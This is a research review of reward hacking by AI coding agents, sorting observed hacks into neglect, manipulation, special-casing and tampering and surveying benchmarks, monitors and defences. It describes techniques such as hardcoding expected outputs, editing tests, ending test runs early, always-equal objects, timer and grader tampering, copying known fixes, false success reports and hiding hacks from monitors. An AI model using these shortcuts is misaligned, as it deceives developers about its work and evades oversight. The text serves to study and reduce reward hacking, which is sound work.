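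Hackability doesn't separate neglect from manipulation either, because its definition is symmetric in the measure P and the value V. Swapping the two turns a measure that omits two useful rooms into one that rewards two useless actions. Both pairs are hackable. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between tampering and other hacks somewhat imprecise. Their definition also describes what could go wrong rather than what an agent did, so a hackable measure may cause no loss in training.

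Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking by its result. They require P and V to be positively correlated across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as a model before further training. Hacking occurs if optimising P then produces a policy with a lower V than the reference policy. As in Courty and Marschke's test, a correlation that held before optimisation breaks down under it, but this definition also requires V to fall.

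Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the original correlation, and let p and v be the average gains in P and V, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Then

v ≥ (p − √((1 − ρ²)·D)) / ρ.

A share 1 − ρ² of the variance in P is unrelated to V, and a policy can exploit that part only by moving away from the reference. If ρ = 0.8 and P rises by p = 1, a divergence of 1.44 guarantees that V rises by at least 0.35. With a divergence of 4 and the same rise in P, the lower bound on the change in V is −0.25, so V may have fallen.

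Under this definition, neglect alone is not hacking if the rewarded work improves and the unrewarded work stays the same, because V rises. METR's finding that maintainers approved more code from successive models is an example. Crowding out is hacking if it lowers V by more than the improvement in the rewarded work raises it. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, models met more of the constraints but gave worse answers, so whether they were hacking depends on how much the user cares about each. Manipulation is also hacking only if V falls overall. A model that adds useless padding to an improved answer may still raise V, while one that replaces a working date converter with a table of five answers lowers it.

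## Which kind the observed reward hacks are

Skalse, Laidlaw and their colleagues define reward hacking by comparing scores with value, so their definitions can show that a model hacked a reward but not how. To tell neglect from manipulation, researchers have to look at what the model did.

Several early cases involving coding agents date from 2025, and nearly all are manipulation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. The model found the answer the grader had calculated, returned it as the program's output and interfered with the timer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes another OpenAI model that, while training on coding tasks, learned to end the test run before all the tests had run and to trigger an error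 that made the testing software skip a test.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told an Anthropic model about several hacks, then trained it on coding tasks where those hacks would work. The model learned to end the test run early, to rewrite the report of the results, and to return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with.

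None of these actions helps someone who wants working code. But the cases are weak evidence of how common manipulation is compared with neglect. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose their tasks because they were vulnerable to reward hacking, and manipulation is easier to recognise than neglect. A command that ends the tests early has no legitimate use in a solution, while a missing feature looks like ordinary unfinished work.

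### Sorting the behaviours

The table below sorts the behaviours that researchers have recorded in coding agents. The harness is the software that runs the tests and records the results.

| Behaviour | Effect on the measure | Effect on value | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardcoding the expected outputs | Raises it | None | Special-casing |
| Editing tests so that they pass | Raises it | None, or harm if the tests stay that way | Tampering |
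| Altering the harness or the timer | Raises it | None | Tampering |
| Ending the test run early | Raises it | None | Tampering |
| Copying a known solution | Raises it | Depends on what the principal wants | Manipulation or honest work |
| Skipping a step that nobody checks | None | Lowers it | Neglect |
| Fixing only the cases that the tests cover | Raises it | Some | Mostly neglect |

The first two rows are the hacks that *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made easy for agents to study how well different methods detect them. The object that equals anything doesn't fit neatly in either row. It leaves the test files intact but stops the tests from comparing anything, so it is closer to tampering.

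Copied solutions are harder to classify. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so the official fix already exists. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that most reward hacking in its tests of coding agents used the public web or a project's stored history. In one run, an agent using Cursor's Composer 2.5 model found the official fix in the project's history and applied it.

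A project's maintainers might be happy with a copied fix, because a correct fix is worth the same to them whether the agent wrote it or found it. But a copied fix doesn't help a company that uses the benchmark to learn how well an agent solves new problems. It also doesn't help a developer who is training the agent, because the next user's bug may have no published fix. In George Baker's vector model, copying has a positive weight in the maintainers' value and a weight of zero in the developer's, so it is manipulation only from the developer's point of view.

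When an agent skips a step, the kind of reward hack depends on whether the agent also hides the omission. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes tasks in which an agent can skip a verification step. Suppose an agent is supposed to check a data file for errors before calculating an average, but the grader looks only at the average. Skipping the check is neglect. If the grader also looks for a note that the check took place, and the agent writes one without checking, the note is manipulation.

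Narrow fixes range from neglecting part of the task to special-casing the tests. Suppose all five dates in the tests for a date converter fall after 1900. A converter that works for every date after 1900 but fails for earlier ones does part of the task. One that recognises only the five test dates does nothing useful. A reviewer can tell them apart by checking what the code does with a date after 1900 that isn't in the tests.

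### The Qwen study

*The Verification Horizon*, which the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models published in June 2026, counts several of these behaviours separately. The team trained coding agents on real bugs from public projects and rewarded them when their fixes passed the tests. To make reward hacking harder, it had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, because these could contain the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then examined what a model called Qwen-Turbo did on the training tasks, including its commands, edits and use of the network.

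The last column of the table multiplies the first two, to show how often a behaviour occurred in a run that earned the reward.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs | Share of all runs with both the behaviour and a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.0% | 51.6% | 15.5% |
| Repository-history mining | 21.1% | 56.6% | 11.9% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8% | 56.4% | 5.0% |
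| Harness tampering | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.4% |
| External fix lookup | 7.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.3% | 72.3% | 3.1% |
| Test tampering | 3.7% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

A single run can show several behaviours, so the shares can't be added together, but tampering with the tests or the harness occurred in at most 12 percent of runs. Fitting the solution to the visible tests was far more common, and that category could include both narrow fixes and special-casing.

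The Qwen team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", meaning they could be hacks. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons and sometimes have to change its tests. So the first column shows how often the model did something suspicious, which is an upper limit on how often it did something wrong.

Runs with five of the seven behaviours had pass rates below the 60 percent average. The Qwen team suggests that hardening had reduced the advantage of these shortcuts. That may be right, but the model may also have turned to shortcuts when it was stuck. Suppose it passes 20 percent of the hardest tasks honestly and 41 percent when it tampers with the harness. Tampering would then about double its chance of a reward, but runs with tampering would still have a pass rate well below average. Comparing runs on the same task with and without tampering would help separate these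 explanations.

Retrieving a solution was the clearest exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average. Looking up a fix elsewhere was also associated with slightly more success. Both involve copying, which hardening the environment can't always prevent because the agent decides where to look for information while it works.

The Qwen team therefore added a monitor to the training. It checked each run for a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix or opening a page that showed it, and penalised runs that matched. After each stage of training, an automated reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the list. The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, averaging the results:

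| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Runs that triggered it and passed the tests | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Runs that passed without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All runs that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the rate of clean passes rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the test score would have thought the monitor had made the model worse. *The Verification Horizon* credits the fall in hacked solutions to both the monitor and a filter that removed unclear tasks and tasks whose tests didn't match the instructions. The table, however, compares training with and without the monitor.

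Nearly all the Qwen team's examples of the monitor's patterns are ways to find an existing fix. The fall from 28.57 to 0.56 percent is therefore good evidence that the model stopped openly looking for answers, but weaker evidence about special-casing or tampering. The monitor also supplied both the penalty and the count, so if the model had learned to copy in a way that the monitor missed, the copied solutions would have counted as clean. Updating the list of patterns makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

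The Qwen team saw a different hack when a language model graded an agent's web pages from their source code and fixed screenshots. The agent learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A grader that clicked through the pages and judged how they behaved didn't have this problem. The extra code was padding, so this was manipulation. It wasn't tampering, because the agent exploited the grader's bias toward longer code without changing the grader.

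### SpecBench and the gap between two scores

SpecBench, a benchmark that Weco AI released in May 2026, compares the results of two sets of tests instead of looking for suspicious actions as a monitor does. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program from a written description. The programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see 1,779 tests, each of which checks a single feature. Another 2,783 are held out, and most of these check whether the features work together.

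The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Weco AI treats it as the amount of reward hacking, reasoning that a genuine solution should pass both sets. *Building to the Test* (2026), a guide to checking the work of OpenAI's Codex agent, calls it a measure of the "reward-hacking surface".

Four of the programs that Weco AI tested show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points |
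| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Compiler" made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with separate handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. To build the first compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through a real compiler already on the machine and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored output. This is pure special-casing, and it does not work on programs outside the visible tests.

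The agent had already written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. But it ran inside a search procedure that tried many versions and kept the one with the highest visible score, which was the table. Value, as measured by the held-out tests, fell from 43 percent to zero. This is a real example of a shortcut replacing the work, as a table of five dates replaces a date converter.

The SQL database is a different case. SQL is a language for querying databases, with separate commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The agent wrote separate code for each command, and each piece did what its visible test required, but the pieces didn't share information. If a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code couldn't find the column that the join had added.

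Each of those pieces performs a real function, so this is neglect. The agent left out the shared design that would have let the commands work together, and the visible tests gave no credit for it. Weco AI also says the agent was not deliberately hacking here, although it counts the whole 65-point gap as reward hacking.

Claude's C Compiler is an even clearer case of neglect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a well-known set of more than 900 C programs as its tests. All of those programs are valid, so the tests never checked whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. The compiler passes more than 97 percent of SpecBench's tests that combine features in valid programs, but it accepts many programs it should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

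The gap of 14.5 points probably understates this neglect, because 150 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests for compilers come from the set that Claude's developers had used. The compiler passes all of that set, but its pass rate on the other 149 tests works out to about two thirds.

Held-out tests can identify special-casing when they check the same behaviour as the visible tests. SpecBench's held-out tests mostly check different behaviour, so we can't tell the kind of failure from the size of the gap between visible and held-out scores. It would help if Weco AI added a third set, made up of new tests of single features. The lookup table should fail these tests, and the separate SQL handlers should mostly pass them.

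Without such tests, Weco AI inspected the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features work only in isolation, programs that miss unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Isolated features and missed cases were much more common among the failures, and weaker models produced more programs with isolated features than stronger ones. By number of programs, then, most failures on SpecBench were due to neglect or inability rather than manipulation.

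### Longer tasks and longer searches

The gap grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Neglect would explain this growth well because, as with the tools in Wang and Huang's argument, combinations of features multiply faster than the features themselves, while each visible test still covers only one. But larger programs are also harder to write, so the growth could equally reflect the agents' limited ability.

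Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but smaller models had larger gaps. The search procedure affected the gap less than the strength of the model did. Claude Code, for example, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of the three procedures Weco AI tried.

Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. This is probably partly because a longer search can increase both neglect and manipulation. Each new attempt can patch one failing visible test without improving the design that the features share. It also gives the agent another chance to find an exploit, which the procedure will keep if its visible score is high enough.

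In an earlier study, Weco AI found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program on its own, and the true goal was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. More tasks succeeded on the visible score than on the true goal, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

### Neglect or inability

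The obvious objection to SpecBench is that an agent may try its best and still fail to combine features because it doesn't know how. Such an agent isn't gaming the visible tests, which are too easy to show its limits.

Weco AI's case for calling the gap "reward hacking" rests on the agent's instructions. The written description specifies what the whole program should do, and the held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements. An agent that builds only what the visible tests check has therefore satisfied the measure without doing what was asked. The developer also suffers the same harm either way, because a nearly perfect score hides the fact that the program doesn't work.

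This is a reasonable argument about the score, but it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. Neglect and inability have different remedies, and a small change to the earlier neglect case shows why. Let V = a1 + a2 and P = a1, where a1 is work on single features and a2 is work on combining them. Let the second kind of work be harder, so that the agent's costs are

½a1² + ½c·a2².

With a bonus on P, the agent chooses a2 = 0. If the principal could reward V directly, with b = 1, the agent would choose a2 = 1/c, so the value lost because of the measure is 1/c. This loss is 1 when c is 1, but only 0.05 when c is 20, because an agent that finds combination so hard would do little of it even under a perfect measure. Neglect is the part of the shortfall that a better reward would remove, and the rest is due to the agent's inability.

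In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Weco AI added tests of combined features to the visible set in two stages and left the held-out set unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently do much of the missing work once the visible tests covered it, so most of that gap seems to have come from neglect. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, which suggests that the agents were unable to do the work. On the C compiler task it rose by 25 points. Weco AI thinks the agents struggled there because the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected parts of the code.

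The SQL result is encouraging but imprecise. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each test is worth about 9 points in a run. Harder visible tests may also lower the visible score, which would shrink the gap even if the program got no better. Changes in the held-out score alone would be easier to interpret.

Economists rarely have to separate neglect from inability, because they usually assume that the agent could do the unmeasured work if it paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom, for example, assume that a teacher knows how to encourage creative thinking. For an AI system, that assumption needs to be checked for each task.

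### Temporary repairs

Some behaviours stay ambiguous even when researchers have a full record of what the agent did. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 20 emergencies in live business software, such as a messaging service whose messages are badly delayed. The agent has an hour to find and repair the fault. To pass, it must get the service running normally under continued traffic, with a repair that survives a restart or a repeat of whatever caused the fault. It must also stay within its permissions and leave protected data intact.

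Fu and colleagues count it as an exploit when an agent intentionally substitutes a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. A temporary recovery still has value because people can use the service again, and an engineer on call might do the same before looking for the cause. If the score depended only on whether the service was running, an agent could neglect durability and get the full score for part of the work. Turning off the traffic to lower the error rate would be manipulation, because it makes the figures look better without helping anyone.

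Incident-Arena tests whether repairs last, so an agent that makes only a temporary repair normally fails. In 782 of 1,948 failed runs, the agent left a change that could not survive a restart or the next trigger. These runs don't count as reward hacking, because the agents didn't score well, and many were probably honest mistakes.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent still reported in 11 of 17 runs that it had solved the problem. According to the records, in all 11 it had tested its repair during the brief moment when the fix worked. These false reports came from too much confidence in a single check, though they could easily look like deception.

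There was also one plain case of attempted tampering. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the system that did the grading. Fu and colleagues blame their own environment, which left out some of the requirements for submitting a repair. Even if the omission explains why the agent did it, the action could have helped only its score.

Because their definition of an exploit depends on intention, Fu and colleagues asked language models to judge the runs. Four judges each scored the same 2,272 runs:

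| Judge | Runs flagged as at least suspicious | Runs classed as exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges agreed more about which runs were worse than about how to label them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the runs very similarly (rank correlation 0.85) but gave the same label to only 51 percent of them. The reported rate of suspicious behaviour could therefore be 15 percent or 68 percent, depending on the judge. All four judges found exploits uncommon.

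### How the balance depends on what a study counts

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding model at Microsoft Research and then searched its runs for reward hacking. A simple program flagged 21.3 percent of the runs for suspicious actions such as editing test files or looking at the project's history. Three language models then reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed by majority vote that the model had attempted a hack in only 2.5 percent of all runs. Most of these attempts weakened a test that counted towards the score. None succeeded, because the system restored the original tests before grading. The rate of reward hacking in this one study was therefore 21.3 percent, 2.5 percent or zero, depending on whether one counts suspicious actions, attempts or successes.

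Counts based on results can be much higher. In its earlier study of small programs for graphics chips, Weco AI counted an attempted improvement as reward hacking whenever the visible score improved but performance on the true goal did not, and 73.8 percent of attempts qualified. Some of these may have been real improvements to a part of the program too small to matter, which few people would call hacks.

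More importantly, the two approaches find different failures. Studies that search for suspicious actions mostly find manipulation, because that is what they search for. Neither Kim and colleagues' screen nor the Qwen team's monitor would flag the SQL database with separate handlers, since the agent did nothing suspicious while writing it. Studies that compare visible and held-out scores also find neglect and inability, but they can miss copying. An agent that submitted the official solution after finding it online would pass both sets of tests, so the gap between its scores would be zero, although the Qwen team would count the run as hacked. *ImpossibleBench* avoids both problems by giving agents tests that contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions, but this design can't detect neglect.

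The evidence so far suggests a rough division by task. When agents build large programs from a description, most of the missing value comes from work that the visible tests don't reward or that the agent can't do. When agents fix old bugs in public projects, copying raises scores more than any other recorded shortcut, and whether it is manipulation depends on why the principal wanted the fix. Special-casing and tampering seem to be less common than either, at least in hardened environments.

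Exploits are rare but still matter, because a single one can destroy all of a program's value. Suppose that 3 in 100 programs are lookup tables with a gap of 97 points, and 30 in 100 have isolated features, like the SQL database, with a gap of 65. The lookup tables would add about 3 points to the average gap, and the programs with isolated features about 20. Neglect would do more damage in total, but a developer relying on a single program would lose far more if it were a lookup table.

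## What makes reward hacking more or less common

Neglect and manipulation should respond differently to changes in working conditions, so experiments that change one condition at a time offer another way to tell them apart. In the earlier model of manipulation, an agent does c/k units of manipulation for each unit of work, where c is the difficulty of honest work and k is the difficulty of the shortcut. Manipulation should therefore increase when honest work gets harder or the shortcut gets easier. Neglect depends on which work earns a reward and how hard the unrewarded work is, not on whether a shortcut exists.

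### Harder honest work

If honest work becomes harder while the shortcuts stay the same, c rises and manipulation should become more common. Neglect should increase only if the harder work takes effort that would otherwise have gone into unrewarded work.

Thaman tested this in the Reward Hacking Benchmark of May 2026. Agents clean data, search logs, speed up programs and rebuild damaged datasets, while a monitor records every command and file they use. Fixed rules then flag exploits, and a hidden grader separately checks whether the result is correct. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls (commands or file operations) when done honestly. The model instead found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention, and copied the answers in two calls.

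Across 13 models from four developers, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The largest category, at 31 percent of exploits, was faking or skipping required steps, which mixes manipulation with neglect. Using leaked answers made up 24 percent and tampering 19 percent.

The benchmark also has harder variants of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on these variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. They rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3, and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last increase is too small to be significant by itself, but the overall pattern is clear.

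For the seven models with the highest rates, exploits became 1.6 to 2.1 times as common, while honest solutions needed 1.9 times as many tool calls. This is close to what c/k predicts, but the match may be partly luck, because the benchmark counts runs with any exploit and not the amount of manipulation in each. Some of the increase could also reflect extra opportunities to exploit. Thaman reports that the harder variants offered the same routes for exploitation, but they contained more decoy files, which agents should not be able to reach under the benchmark's own hardening policy.

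Exploits also became more common when agents had to complete several steps in a row. A longer chain gives an agent more chances to cheat, so some increase would occur even if its behaviour at each step stayed the same, but the rates jumped at chains of five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer check their own work.

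### Faulty and impossible tests

If a test requires a wrong answer, no honest solution can pass it. In that case c is effectively infinite, and an agent that pursues the score can raise the score only by manipulation. Neglect should stay the same, because a faulty test gives the agent no new reason to skip work that the tests don't measure.

*EvilGenie* contains 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Nine have faulty tests, usually because the tests accept only one of several valid answers. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared how three coding agents behaved on these nine problems and on the rest. They distinguished hardcoded answers from "heuristic" solutions, which work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem.

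| Agent | Hardcoding, sound tests | Hardcoding, faulty tests | Heuristics, sound tests | Heuristics, faulty tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |

Hardcoding rose sharply for all three agents. Heuristic solutions, such as a date converter that works only for dates after 1900, are closer to neglect or inability. Claude Code, the only agent that wrote many of them, did so about as often with sound tests as with faulty ones. Both results fit the predictions, but with only nine faulty problems, each run changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

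Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately made tests faulty. They started with 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer so that it contradicted the task's written description. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The instructions told them to follow the written description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, and Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the "cheating rate".

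GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. The difference makes sense if contradictory tests raise k. An agent can match a single wrong answer by adding a special case to the code, but to pass contradictory tests it must edit a test or make the same code give different results at different times. Some models did the latter, for example by counting how often a test had called a function. On the contradictory tests, OpenAI's models used a mix of methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

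GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of ImpossibleBench's contest problems with one altered answer. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found far more hardcoding on the faulty contest problems in their benchmark, EvilGenie, and suggest that models are more willing to hardcode a valid alternative answer than a wrong one. The gap may also come from the instructions, because ImpossibleBench's main results use a strict prompt that tells agents to stop when a test is wrong, and EvilGenie's agents received no such instruction.

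Cheating in ImpossibleBench was more common when the original task was easy. This is compatible with Thaman's result, though the two seem to conflict, because the altered tests make it impossible to pass honestly regardless of the original task's difficulty. Difficulty can therefore affect only how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that even an agent that wants to cheat may need longer to understand a complicated project. Manipulation should therefore increase in Thaman's harder variants, which raise c, and decrease in harder SWE-bench tasks with impossible tests, which mainly raise k.

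Some passes on impossible tasks do no harm. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld note that many of the recorded hacks corrected a wrong test, which a developer might welcome even though the instructions prohibited it.

### Stronger models

Greater ability should reduce shortfalls in unrewarded work to the extent that inability causes them. It could increase or decrease manipulation, because it lowers both c and k.

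Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, while *SpecBench*, the Weco AI benchmark (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap between visible and held-out scores for stronger models. The two benchmarks measure different things, and the model with cost k shows how both results can be true.

The same improvement in a model can make it look more honest on ordinary tasks and less honest on impossible ones. Suppose a new model finds honest work four times as easy as its predecessor did, and shortcuts twice as easy. The difficulty of honest work, c, falls to a quarter, while the difficulty of shortcuts, k, falls only to a half, so manipulation per unit of work halves on an ordinary task. On an impossible task, the agent does b/k units of manipulation, where b is the strength of the incentive, so manipulation doubles.

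SpecBench's gap also results largely from neglect and inability, so a smaller gap shows that stronger models built more complete programs. It is little evidence of whether they would cheat when they couldn't solve a task honestly. ImpossibleBench's cheating rate has its own bias, because it counts only successful cheating. A weaker model that tries to fool the tests and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

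A model's ability is a poor predictor of how often it reward hacks. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of tasks with an exploit rate of 0 percent, while o3 completed 87.9 percent with an exploit rate of 11.8 percent. Zhong and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Differences in training are a likely reason. Reinforcement learning should increase both neglect and manipulation if the score rewards them. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5).

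This does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero also lacked the training on examples that might have discouraged exploits. The Claude 4.5 models had reinforcement learning as part of a broader process, and none of their runs on the standard tasks contained an exploit, so the rest of the training seems to matter too.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained four small open-weight models on coding tasks whose grader had three known weaknesses. When the prompt described those weaknesses, the pass rate rose during training, but a stricter grader still failed almost every solution. The models also learned to exploit the grader when they knew of the weaknesses only from earlier training documents. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce manipulation,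 at least in models that already know a shortcut and train against a grader that rewards it.

### Hardening

Closing a shortcut raises k, so manipulation should fall. Neglect should stay the same unless the new defences also check work that nobody checked before. Agents may also switch to another shortcut, as some American firms did when the law restricted accounting adjustments.

Thaman tried four defences separately and then together:

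| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the defences removed almost 88 percent of exploits. The results show little sign that agents switched to other shortcuts. If they had, each defence would have achieved little alone, and the combined reduction would have been larger than the sum of the separate ones. It was smaller, at 5.7 percentage points against a sum of 8.5, so the defences mostly overlapped. The checks on each step may also have reduced neglect, because they made it harder to skip work unnoticed.

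The share of correct results hardly changed, at 83.2 percent before hardening and 82.8 percent after. Hardening evidently didn't interfere with honest work, but this doesn't show that agents that had been cheating began to solve the tasks honestly. The hidden grader already rejected many faked results, so the success rate would stay the same if those agents stopped faking and failed instead.

ImpossibleBench shows that a defence can block one kind of cheating and leave others open. Making the tests read-only reduced cheating most for models that usually edited them, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still special-case the expected answers or write objects that count as equal to anything. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Developers who want agents to learn from test results therefore have to leave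 some shortcuts open or catch them in other ways, as the Qwen team's monitor did with copied fixes.

### Instructions and a way to report faults

Telling an agent not to cheat should reduce manipulation if the agent gives any weight to instructions. It should have less effect on neglect, because an agent that has left something out may not recognise the omission as cheating.

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on contest problems with contradictory tests. All four told agents not to modify the tests. With the loosest prompt, which also told agents to pass every test, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of tasks and o3 in over 85 percent. With the strictest, which told agents to stop and explain if a test was wrong, the rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

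Conflicting instructions may explain part of this change. An agent told both to follow the description and to pass tests that contradict it has to disobey one instruction, so some of the 92 percent may reflect a poor choice between the two. On the SWE-bench tasks, loosening the strict prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54 to 66 percent.

Agents also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

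In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) measured the effect of prohibiting reward hacking separately from the effect of providing a way to report faults. Under each condition, eight models attempted nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests five times each, for a total of 360 runs. Some runs included a written policy against reward hacking, some a tool for reporting faults to a human, and some both. Gomez counted every hardcoded answer and every edit to a test file as reward hacking, even if the agent's solution was correct.

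| Condition | Hardcoding | Test edits with a correct solution | Other test edits | Share of runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 5 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 16 | 6 | 15.0% |
| Policy | 12 | 18 | 5 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.3% |

The policy alone cut hardcoding by 76 percent, from 50 cases to 12, but test tampering by only 34 percent, from 35 to 23. Two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 test edits across the four conditions, so the weaker effect on tampering may be due more to those models than to the nature of tampering. OpenAI's models also lacked the text-editing tool that the others had, which may have made edits less convenient for them.

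In most of the edits, the agent had solved the problem and then changed a faulty test that might have rejected its solution. Such an edit could improve the test. But agents mentioned the edit in the submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 cases, so a developer would seldom have known that the test had changed. Excluding edits that came with a correct solution, the rate of reward hacking was 15.3 percent with neither measure, 4.7 percent with the policy alone, and 3.6 percent with both. Adding the tool to the policy therefore mostly reduced edits by agents that had already solved the problem.

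A short warning in the prompt, without the full policy or the tool, reduced reward hacking only to 16.9 percent, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 24.4 to 48.9 percent. With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether. The wording differed slightly between conditions, which may account for some of the combined effect.

The wording of Gomez's policy covers some neglect, since it requires a "correct, general solution" and prohibits agents from skipping required checks. But agents produced correct solutions in 53.1 percent of runs with the policy and 50.6 percent without it, which is no clear improvement. The policy stopped shortcuts but didn't get agents to do much more of the real work, perhaps because they couldn't do it.

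In SpecBench's SQL database task, the written description did not prevent a gap, but visible tests of combined features narrowed it. This is another reason to think that improving the measure may reduce neglect more than a stronger warning would.

An instruction can help if it names the work that agents are neglecting. Reporting a faulty test is useful to the developer but doesn't raise the test score, so an agent can neglect it. Gomez's agents often recognized problems with the tests without reporting them. Across all conditions, including the short warning, they expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3 percent of runs, but raised a concern in the submitted answer in only 11.8 percent. They filed reports in 16.4 percent of runs when they had a tool for reporting faults and instructions on when to use it, and in 26.4 percent when the policy also required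 them to report conflicts. All but one of the 154 reports identified the real fault.

These experiments used models whose training was complete. Instructions may be less effective when training continues to reward the behaviour they prohibit. Hu and colleagues included prohibitions in the prompts of some models during reinforcement learning, and found that this delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. The models often hid the hack in their reasoning or presented it as legitimate.

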